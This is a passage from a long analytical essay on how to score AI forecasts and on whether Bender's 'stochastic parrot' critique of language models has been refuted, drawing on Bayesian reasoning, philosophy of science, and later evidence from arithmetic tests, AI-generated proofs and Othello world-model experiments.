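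Denrell thinks the people who said that Elvis or the Beatles would not succeed were probably being sensible, given the evidence they had. The same may be true of someone who doubted in 2015 that AI would ever write a decent essay, since most technologies that enthusiasts promise do not arrive on time.

Outcome bias makes the forecasters look wiser than they were, because they get credit for the result whatever their reasoning. But hindsight bias can make them look less impressive, because progress from GPT-3 to today's systems now seems inevitable. Old forecasts are the best protection against hindsight bias. Steinhardt's contestants had money at stake and still forecast scores on MATH that were far too low, so the progress was not obvious at the time.

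Doubters also tend not to publish forecasts. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 has a date to announce, while someone who thinks the whole idea is silly usually sees little reason to write down a probability for it. Suppose that out of 100 people with a view on AI, 40 expect fast progress and 30 of those publish a forecast, while 60 expect slow progress and only 6 publish. If progress is fast, 30 of the 36 published forecasts, or 83%, turn out right, although only 40% of the people were. If progress had been slow, just 17% of the published forecasts would have been right, and journalists would be describing AI forecasters as gullible.

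So the success of published AI forecasts as a group is weak evidence that the people who publish them are insightful. It doesn't vindicate the doubters either. In this example, the 54 who stayed silent were also wrong, and they avoided a bad score only because they didn't publish.

### Why the date of a prediction matters

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author already knew and built it to fit. They call building a theory to fit known facts "accommodation." John Maynard Keynes thought in 1921 that the difference did not matter, while Ronald Giere argued in the 1980s that only predicted facts could support a theory.

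Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), took a position in between. Overfitting means making a theory so flexible that it captures accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Suppose a benchmark's top score was 10, 20, 31 and 39 in four successive years. A straight line fits these points well but not perfectly, and predicts about 50 and 59 for the next two years. A cubic curve has enough adjustable parameters to pass through all four points exactly, but it predicts an implausible 40 and then 30.

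A theorist who already has the data can always overfit by adding adjustable parts to a theory until everything fits, but one who predicts new data correctly has probably avoided this. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggested that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when the theorist's procedure fails to guard against overfitting. On this view, the date of a prediction is evidence of how someone reasoned, and it matters less to a person who can examine the reasoning directly.

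Nostalgebraist could read Cotra's 2020 model and see that it depended on one or two shaky numbers, regardless of when it was written. Most people can't do this, so when they judge a forecaster's credibility, it matters a great deal whether the forecaster expected in 2020 that larger models would work or explained in 2024 why they had. This is also why it is so bad to pretend to have predicted something. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, cites a passage in which the philosopher Gardner compared lying about this to fabricating experimental results.

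Kokotajlo's 2021 story does well on this test because he could not have fitted it to chatbots that did not yet exist. Many current explanations of AI progress, by enthusiasts and by critics, do less well. Someone who explains after each new model comes out why its abilities were bound to appear, or why they do not count, may be right, but could have fitted the explanation to the facts.

### Were the forecasters chosen in advance?

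The forecasters' defenders have a good reply to the charge of selection after the fact. Matthews described the people at the Google conference in print in 2015, and he was complaining about them, so he can't have picked them because they turned out to be right.

But he did pick them again in 2026. In 2015 other journalists were presumably meeting people with equally bold ideas about cryptocurrency, life extension or nuclear fusion, and those who met people who turned out to be wrong have less reason to write an essay about it now. Suppose there were 20 such groups, each with an independent 10% chance of being right about its technology by luck. The chance that at least one would be right, and that someone could therefore write a similar essay about it, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

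Naming a group in advance doesn't change the Bayes factor for that group. If people with insight had a 50% chance of being right about AI, and people without it had a 10% chance, the group's success gives a factor of 5 whether a journalist met them in 2015 or a historian found them later. That is respectable evidence, equivalent to between three and four correct even-odds predictions, but far weaker than ten. This factor must still be multiplied by the prior odds that such a group had insight. If one group in 20 did, the probability that this group had insight is about 21%.

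The main advantage of an early date is that it keeps the people who were wrong in the sample. An excellent test would be to take the list of people who attended in 2015 and grade everything they had predicted by then, but nobody appears to have done this. Matthews's account is based on the people he remembers, and he remembers Askell and Shlegeris best partly because of what they went on to do. For now, the contests and surveys that recruited forecasters before the outcome are better evidence, and they favour the AI experts only modestly.

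Another reply is that a detailed story is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question. This is true, but the strength of the reply depends on how easy the details were to guess. Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 claims completely right. If the claims were independent and each had a 30% chance of coming true by luck, a guesser would get at least 19 right only about once in 430 attempts, compared with 37% of the time if each had a 50% chance.

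Some of Kokotajlo's claims were easy and others were hard, and many were linked, since they would come true together if companies kept building bigger chatbots. But very few people published anything comparable in 2021, so selection after the fact is a weaker objection to him than to almost any other famous forecaster. Among thousands of such stories, one would be bound to look prophetic, but with only a handful, luck is a much less likely explanation.

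### Forecasts as design documents

Even if luck can't explain the forecasters' success, they may have been right because they, or the people they listened to, were building what they predicted. Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, makes this argument sharply in *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He complains that we are supposed to be impressed by how much the AI "doomsayers" got right, while nobody mentions that their predictions are also the performance targets of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. In his view, scenarios such as AI 2027 are "design documents, not forecasts," drawn from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors.

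Recht distinguishes scientists, who try to find out how the world behaves, from engineers, who can make it behave as they want if they have enough resources. Progress in AI has been exponential partly because spending on it has been exponential. He mentions Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which also extended exponential curves to predict disaster. Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, but no industry was trying to make that happen.

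Two days later, Recht added evidence in *The Reverent in the Right* (2026). Anthropic was already pitching automated programming in 2021, so a forecaster who predicted it may just have been reporting the plan. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that a dangerous AI would need, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and Recht thinks AI companies have been working through the list ever since. He calls AI 2027 "Bostrom fan fiction" with some concrete predictions added, many of which had already happened or have not come true. The stock market, for example, was supposed to rise 30% this year.

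Influence does weaken the evidence. Suppose an event is 80% likely to happen if a forecaster has insight into where the technology is going, and 20% likely if the forecaster is naming something at random. The Bayes factor in favour of insight is 4. Now suppose the forecaster's friends run a large company and, half the time, can bring about an event that would not otherwise have happened. Then

P(prediction comes true given insight) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

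P(prediction comes true given no insight) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and the Bayes factor falls to 1.5. With complete control it would be 1, and the success would be no evidence of insight at all.

But companies do not have that kind of control. Many of their plans failed or took much longer than expected, and a forecaster has to know which ones will work. If the forecasts only described what companies planned to build, company leaders should have been the most accurate forecasters. Todd found instead that they were the main group to overestimate recent progress, whereas most outsiders underestimated it. Amodei presumably knew Anthropic's plans better than anyone, yet he expected AI to take over the world's programming much sooner than it did.

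Recht himself concedes that in 2016 people at OpenAI clearly did not expect automated coding to work this well, judging by what they were working on. If he is right, an outsider who did expect it was not copying OpenAI's plan.

The objection is also stronger against some forecasts than others. AI 2027 appeared after its lead author had worked at OpenAI, and it drew on a lot of industry talk, but he wrote his 2021 story before he joined. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey are unlikely to have done much to raise the scores they were predicting, though some may have worked on the models.

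Forecasts can influence events even if the forecasters build nothing themselves. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers described this problem in 1995, because a forecast of what will sell can affect which products a company develops. In *the future is constructed not predicted*, a conversation about AI 2027 in the magazine Reboot, the participants began with the puzzle that the scenario's authors hope it won't happen, yet present it as if it were nearly inevitable. They agreed that predicting something affects the future. But a warning will make its author look wrong if it persuades governments to slow AI down, and right if it persuades investors to get in early.

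Someone who wants to know what AI models will be able to do next year can reasonably listen to people who know what the companies are trying to build, even if those people have no deeper insight into AI. A railway timetable is a good guide to when the trains will run, whether or not its author understands trains. But a timetable doesn't help anyone decide whether to build the railway, and someone who thinks AI development should stop can't learn much from a forecast that assumes it will continue.

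Recht also defends the critics he recommends to new graduate students, including the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, whose essays predate today's language models. He admits that none of them would have expected coding agents to work so well, but thinks their criticisms remain valid because they concern the people who make AI and the stories those people tell themselves.

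## What the stochastic-parrot critique asserts and what could refute it

Recht can defend Chiang and Cegłowski because he reads their essays as criticism of the people who make AI, not as forecasts. If Bender's work is also criticism of this kind, the third premise of the argument fails, since it requires the critics to have contradicted the forecasters and been wrong. Her case rests mainly on two papers, from 2020 and 2021. The 2021 paper is more famous, but the 2020 paper contains the clearest predictions about what language models can't do.

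### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to researchers who wrote that language models "understand" text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.) They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. More exactly, it is a set of pairs,

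M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. To understand an expression e is to work out the intent i behind it. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window in a real room. Dictionary meaning is only the start. A person asked to "do a Napoleon" for a photographer has to guess that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

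They illustrate the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

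Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would fail here, since the task requires connecting words to real objects. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and one of the answers was "You're not going to get away with this!"

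The argument behind the story has three steps:

Step 1: Meaning connects language to something outside language.

Step 2: A model that learns only by predicting text receives only form.

Step 3: Form alone does not carry enough information to work out the connection.

Therefore, such a model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller present the conclusion as true a priori, meaning that it needs no experiment to establish it. The first step does follow from the definition, and the second from how they define a language model. But the third is a claim about how much a learner can infer, which neither definition settles. Astronomers know what stars are made of from starlight, without ever having touched one. Similarly, models learn from text written by people who live in the world, and the patterns in that text may reveal a good deal about that world.

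Bender and Koller considered a version of this objection, that enough text might be sufficient. They replied that no amount of listening would be enough for O, because people always have new things to say and he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But here they assume that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise. They had already allowed O to generalise from mangos and nails to coconuts and rope, so the question is how far he can generalise.

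### A paper about the costs of size

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) takes this argument as given and is mostly about other things. Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", asked whether language models could be too big. Developers had gone from BERT, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion.

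"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses environmental harm. It cites an earlier study's estimate that training a single translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person causes in 57 years. It then questions whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody is building similar ones in Dhivehi.

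Bender and colleagues next argued that a large training set is not necessarily diverse. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016 about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data could make the imbalance worse. One team discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

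The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears later in the paper, in a passage on why people mistake a model's output for meaningful writing. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, though the chances may follow a definite pattern, as they do when someone deals cards.

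In the February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) listed the costs and harms that the paper had warned about. The list does not include a limit on what models would be able to do.

### Five claims and what would count against them

The two papers contain at least five claims, and evidence against one is often no evidence against another.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
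|---|---|---|
| Form alone cannot yield meaning | Conceptual, with one step about what a learner can infer | A better definition of meaning, or a text-only learner that works out what words refer to |
| The models contain no model of the world | Empirical, once someone says what a model of the world is | Internal states that track the situation in a text and guide the output |
| Certain tasks will stay beyond them | Empirical | A model of the stated kind that does the tasks reliably |
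| Certain harms will follow from scale | Empirical | Bigger models that cause no more of these harms than smaller ones |
| The field should change course | Recommendation | No observation by itself, but it loses support if the costs are small or the benefits large |

Just before the phrase "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's thoughts. They thought it couldn't be, because the training data never included telling a listener one's thoughts. Researchers can investigate the claim about a model of the world, even though this sounds like another a priori argument. For example, they could give a language model the moves of a board game as text, look inside it for a record of where the pieces are, change that record and see whether the next move changes to match.

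But such an experiment might not refute what the authors meant. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) notes that the passage is about what the text is grounded in, not about everything inside the system. He grants that a language model has a model of "its own" world, the closed system of patterns in its training text, but he thinks this still represents how people talk, not how things are. On his reading, finding a representation of a game board inside the network would not refute the claim. That makes the claim harder to refute, but also much weaker than the one most readers took from the paper.

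Even Salvaggio defends some parts of the sentence less confidently than others. He admits that the remark about training data is easy to rebut, since much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserves the surface of those exchanges but not their intent. He finds the part about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

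The predictions about tasks are the easiest to check. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and another contained no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This claim is falsifiable because it names a kind of system and a task that anyone can mark, and bigger text-only models soon refuted it. Their prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" is vaguer and harder to refute, because a critic can always say that a test the model passed wasn't sensitive enough.

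Bender and colleagues were more careful in 2021. They wrote that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", a claim that can't be tested until someone lists the tasks that can't be approached that way. They also expected models to do very well on benchmarks. Models had already "bulldozed" several tests of language understanding, and Bender and colleagues worried that a big enough model could "cheat its way through" such tests and lead researchers to believe they were building machines that understand.

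The 2021 paper is closest to view C from the earlier example, that scores will keep rising while the models still understand nothing, and not to view B, that AI will soon plateau. It makes only a few minor, hedged forecasts about technical limits. A footnote warns that automatic captions "likely may never be good enough" to replace human ones. Bender and her coauthors also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. The 2020 paper is closer to B, but only for models trained purely on text, and Bender and Koller thought even these might well become important parts of a system that does understand.

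Bender and colleagues predicted harms in more detail than abilities. They expected models to repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training data, extremists to use them to fill message boards with imaginary supporters, and services to use them to write students' term papers. They also cited evidence that bigger models leak more personal information from their training data. These are predictions, but they are hard to score because Bender and colleagues gave no rates or dates and called most of them risks. Finding no extremist message board of this kind would not refute the risk, although finding one would confirm it.

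Most of these harms also don't depend on whether models understand anything. A system that fully understood politics could still write propaganda, and would probably write it better. The main exception is harm caused by mistakes. The paper describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A translator that understood him would not have made that mistake. So if models turn out to be much more capable than Bender expected, some of her warnings become less urgent and others more urgent.

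The recommendation to change course depends on values as well as facts. Someone could expect AI to advance very fast and for that reason agree that developers should stop making models bigger. Good benchmark results weaken one argument for the recommendation, that making models bigger diverts effort from better ways of building language technology. They don't affect the argument about who suffers the environmental harm.

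### How a theory survives a failed prediction

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" qualifies, because a black swan would refute it. But someone who sees a black swan can save the theory by declaring that black birds aren't swans. The claim can then no longer be refuted, but it also no longer helps anyone predict what colour the next swan-like bird will be. Popper objected to people who presented a theory as testable and then changed the definitions when it failed, though he did not think untestable claims were worthless.

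The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why refutation is rarely so simple. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to get a prediction from it. For example, to get from the hypothesis that language models don't understand to the prediction that they will fail an exam, we must also assume that the exam requires understanding. If a model passes, at least one of the two assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the result.

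Probability can help divide the blame. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that models don't understand and 90% sure that a certain task requires understanding, and treats the two questions as independent. If both beliefs are true, no model can do the task. Otherwise, let the chance of success be the same in every case. Then a model does the task. The probabilities of the remaining cases were

no understanding, and the task doesn't need it: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

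understanding, and the task needs it: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

understanding, and the task doesn't need it: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The two probabilities add up to 0.28, so the listener should now be 0.08/0.28, or about 29%, confident that models don't understand. A second listener, who had thought there was a 50% chance that the task needed understanding, would drop from 80% to 0.40/0.60, or about 67%.

How much critics have to concede therefore depends on what they said about the task beforehand. Bender and Koller were confident that the bear problem required a grasp of real objects, so a text-only model that gave good advice about the bear would count heavily against them. Bender and her 2021 co-authors had said that models could cheat their way through language tests, so later passes on such tests did much less to weaken the claim that models lacked understanding.

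Changing an assumption to keep a theory is not always an excuse. By the 1840s astronomers had known for years that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied, but Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found Neptune within a degree of where he told them to look. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. The philosopher Imre Lakatos said that a research programme has a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest surprise.

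The critique once led to a new prediction that proved correct. When BERT did well on tests of reasoning, sceptics suggested that it was using accidental clues in the wording, which implied that its scores would collapse if someone removed the clues. Bender and Koller cite two studies from 2019 in which this happened. In one, researchers added negated versions of the questions in a test of arguments, so that the wording no longer gave away the answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. In the other, BERT did significantly worse than chance on sentences designed to defeat its shortcuts. By the same reasoning, if a model keeps its score after researchers remove the clues, that is evidence against the critics.

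A less promising passage in the same paper discusses translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. They deserve credit for announcing this in advance, but it means that translation could never have counted against them. If critics did the same for exams, programming and mathematics, nothing a model could do would refute the hard core.

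### What a description can't predict

Bender's defenders can answer that she meant the phrase as a description, not a hypothesis. In *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities of human speech*, she told the Philadelphia radio station WHYY that calling the systems stochastic parrots is "a way to make vivid" the idea that they don't understand. On this view, it is a mistake to fault the phrase for failing to predict the progress of AI.

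This defence works for half of the phrase. "Stochastic" and "stitching together" describe how the models of 2020 produced text, and no later achievement can make that description false. But "without any reference to meaning" goes beyond the mechanism, and could be wrong even as a description. Bender also uses the idea as a hypothesis. In an encyclopedia article (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), she offers "an alternative hypothesis" to claims that language models reason. On this hypothesis, the systems are modelling which words tend to follow which, and the people testing them misread the results as reasoning. She adds that high scores don't establish an ability unless someone has a theory of how the system produces the right answers. This standard is demanding but reasonable for scientists who want to know what is going on inside a model.

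If people treat "stochastic parrot" as pure description, they have to give up using it to predict what AI will do. "A machine that adds and compares numbers" accurately describes a chess computer, but it doesn't help anyone guess whether the computer will beat the world champion. Similarly, "stochastic parrot" can't tell anyone whether AI will write most software in five years without a further claim about what parrots can't do.

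If critics say that passing a test is no evidence that a model refers to meaning, they would also have to stop counting failures in their favour. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing a test whether or not it refers to meaning. Its chance of failing is then 20% either way, so a pass and a failure both have a Bayes factor of 1, and neither is evidence about meaning. People who post a chatbot's silly mistake as proof that it is only a parrot are treating "stochastic parrot" as a hypothesis, so they should count the chatbot's impressive successes as evidence against it.

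The phrase "stochastic parrot" is in some tension with Bender's own advice about language. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) sensibly recommends describing computer systems by their function, meaning what people build or use them to do, partly so that people can discuss when and whether to use them. "Stochastic parrot" describes a mechanism, whereas a hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the summaries are wrong.

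### Whether the description fits today's models

The strongest complaint about the phrase "stochastic parrot" is that it describes a kind of system hardly anyone uses now. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper (2026) grants that the term suited the models its authors coined it for. To show what those models were like, she ran GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence instead of answering the question, producing a made-up president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued that text too, with a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her letters.

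Piper thinks it is false to say that today's chatbots merely guess the most likely next word, because they have had so much further training. She points out that a modern chatbot can write deliberately unlikely sentences on request. She would call such systems machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will most approve of.

A reader replied in the comments that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of training. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The reader argued that further training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all of the information comes from the original predictor.

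The two are partly using the word "predict" differently. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to minimise the average of

−log p(next token, given the text so far)

over an enormous amount of existing text. The probability p is then an estimate of what a writer would put next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer adjusts it to maximise the expected reward, which might depend on a person's rating or on whether a program runs. The model still produces a probability for each possible token and picks one, as the commenter said. But those probabilities are no longer estimates of how some existing text continues.

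Suppose 60% of web pages that discuss a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer. A perfect predictor of web pages would give that answer 60% of the time. A model rewarded only for the right answer would learn to rarely give the wrong one. Calling both models next-token predictors is accurate, but it leaves out how often each gives the wrong answer, which matters most to someone trying to solve the puzzle.

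Piper exaggerates how much the later training contributes. She attributes almost all of chatbots' intelligent behaviour to it, but she compares a small model from 2019 with the best systems of 2026, which are also vastly bigger. Bender and colleagues reproduce a 2020 example in which GPT-3, not yet trained to follow instructions, answered questions about a Russian mercenary group fluently and in detail. A better test would compare one large model before and after the later training.

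The scope of Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, which they stated clearly, matters more than the word "predict". The argument covered systems trained only on form. They wrote that it did not apply to systems also trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning, and they called research on combining text with pictures or interaction exciting.

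Bender and Koller applied their argument to computer code, defining the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They argued that a model that has read all the Java on the internet, but has never seen a program run, cannot learn what the programs do. Someone objected that this code includes tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer equipped it to interpret them. Developers now routinely train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding the ones that work. By Bender and Koller's definition, such a model receives information about what programs mean. Their proof therefore does not cover it, and only evidence can show whether it fails to learn the meaning.

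Bender could therefore have kept the 2020 argument and said that it no longer applied to the leading systems, but she has extended its conclusion to them. In the encyclopedia article, she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Her main support is that people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, and can't easily stop when a machine produced the text. This is a very good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands. It explains why A was happy with "Cool idea, great job!", but it could not explain why A survived if she had followed O's instructions and the bear had run away. Some of Piper's examples also include a result that the reader's psychology can't explain. She asked Claude to repair a modification to a video game that had crashed,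 and afterwards the game ran.

Salvaggio defends the wider claim more directly. A chatbot may now be more useful because it can look up whether a train has left the station, but he doesn't think this changes much about meaning, because the news about the train also reaches the model as text. The same could be said of a program's output or a person's rating. But if everything that reaches a computer as symbols counts as mere form, then no computer could learn meaning from any data, including the photographs that Bender and Koller thought might help. Their octopus example doesn't support a claim that broad. The octopus struggled because it had never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller never suggested that seeing one would have been useless.

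## What later evidence says about the testable claims

Bender and Koller claimed that a model trained only on text could not, for example, solve simple sums, advise someone facing a bear, or work out what Java programs do. Current chatbots do all three well. But they have learned from much more than predicting text, so their success is weak evidence against the claim. Older models that learned almost entirely from text are a better test.

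### Sums, bears and code

GPT-3 came out a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) showed it a few worked examples and then tested it on 2,000 new sums for each number of digits. It got all the two-digit sums right, about 80% of the three-digit sums, and only about 10% of the five-digit sums. The researchers also searched its training data for the three-digit sums and found 17 of the 2,000, so copying could explain at most 17 of its roughly 1,600 correct answers. GPT-3 could do sums it had never read, but it hadn't learned the general method, since its accuracy fell so sharply with two more digits.

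The bear example is a weak test of current chatbots. A chatbot's reply will sensibly include advice not to run and a question about what kind of bear it is, but the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had seen only two people's telegrams. An unusual request is more informative. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, cites a 2023 puzzle in which Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, which had reportedly seen only text, to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to arrange the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, lay the laptop on top of them, and then add the bottle and the nail.

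That is a good answer, and web pages about stacking those five things must be rare. But nobody reported building the stack, so a human reader still judged whether the advice made sense. Gyges also thinks the octopus story is persuasive mainly because a real octopus isn't clever or long-lived enough to learn English. If it lived for a million years and read every text message ever sent, it would seem much less obvious that it must fail.

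Bender and Koller's claim about code is harder to check. *CRUXEval* (Gu et al., 2024) asked models to predict the output of 800 short Python functions without running them. GPT-4 got 81% right when it wrote out its reasoning. Code Llama, which was much closer to a pure text predictor, got 46%, far more than guessing would. But the code on the internet includes tests and sample outputs, which Bender and Koller accepted as clues to meaning. A clean test would need a model trained on a great deal of code but none of its output, and hardly anyone has a reason to build one.

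### Proofs that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) meant his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, as a joke, and had to explain this to readers who criticized him for insulting the models.

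Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations have shortcuts. Take a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Its determinant and its permanent are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

In larger tables both are sums of an enormous number of products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns. The minus signs in the determinant allow cancellations that make it quick to compute. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least about

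2^(k × (log n)^(4/3)) steps,

where k is some positive constant. A shortcut would take at most n^c steps for some fixed c, which is the same as 2^(c × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), and that last factor grows without limit, the first expression eventually overtakes the second whatever c is. It does so slowly. If k is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound passes n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so there is still a huge gap between what mathematicians can do and what these proofs exclude.

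"Stitching together" text could mean joining passages the model has read or combining other people's ideas. The 2026 proofs rule out the first meaning as a description of what the best models do. No one had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for the models to copy, and fragments of other proofs rarely fit together. If each line of a 10,000-line proof had a 99.9% chance of following correctly from the earlier ones, the chance that the whole proof was valid would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

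This calculation leaves out the help that the companies' models got from writing their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A model that learns which line failed can try again, so the length of the Riemann proof, 17.4 million lines of Lean, doesn't by itself show that the model rarely makes mistakes. But checking doesn't show the model what to try next. If a proof needed 50 important choices with ten plausible options each, there would be 10⁵⁰ routes, far too many to search blindly, so the model had to be good at choosing.

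The second kind of stitching clearly happened. Fortnow (2026) explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that the best-known human plan for the permanent relied on algebraic geometry, and that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. The proof uses a variant of an older theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one by a rank argument and the other by diagonalization, which Fortnow surveyed in 2000. Anthropic likewise credited decades of earlier human research when a version of Claude raised the share of zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

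Specialists who studied AI proofs in their own areas found some more original than others. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with tricks that experts in neighbouring fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, called the AI proof she studied badly written and its central construction "completely new" and "bizarre", in messages that her husband published (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*). The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said that the VP ≠ VNP result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to a Chinese news report (张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

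Human mathematicians also combine known ideas, so calling the proofs recombination in this sense is a weak criticism. The model still failed on most problems. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried it on about 4,000 open problems and solved around 10%, using roughly three hours of computing on each. Someone who thought language models could only echo their training data would not have predicted even 10%.

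The proofs also weaken Bender's explanation that people read reasoning into the text. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so the result doesn't depend on how generously a person reads a fluent answer. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the Riemann proof, and the programs confirmed every step. Aaronson adds that several AI results without Lean certificates have needed retracting, but none with them. Bender's warning about generous readers still applies to proofs that haven't been checked by machine.

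The proofs don't settle whether Claude knows what a prime number is. Lean checks a proof purely by its form, so a critic can say that mathematics is where a machine that only handles form should do well. Gyges replies that mathematical objects are themselves formal structures, and that the line between form and meaning disappears in mathematics. The proofs are good evidence that the models grasp some meaning if Gyges is right, but very weak evidence if meaning must be about something outside language, as Bender and Koller held.

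Mathematicians have a different complaint, which is about what people understand. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A system could write an unreadable proof whether it understood everything or nothing.

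### Looking for a world inside the model

Researchers have run the board-game experiment outlined earlier with Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to choose a legal move.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the moves the model predicted were illegal. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began on a particular one of the four possible opening squares. On those games, only 0.02% of its predicted moves were illegal.

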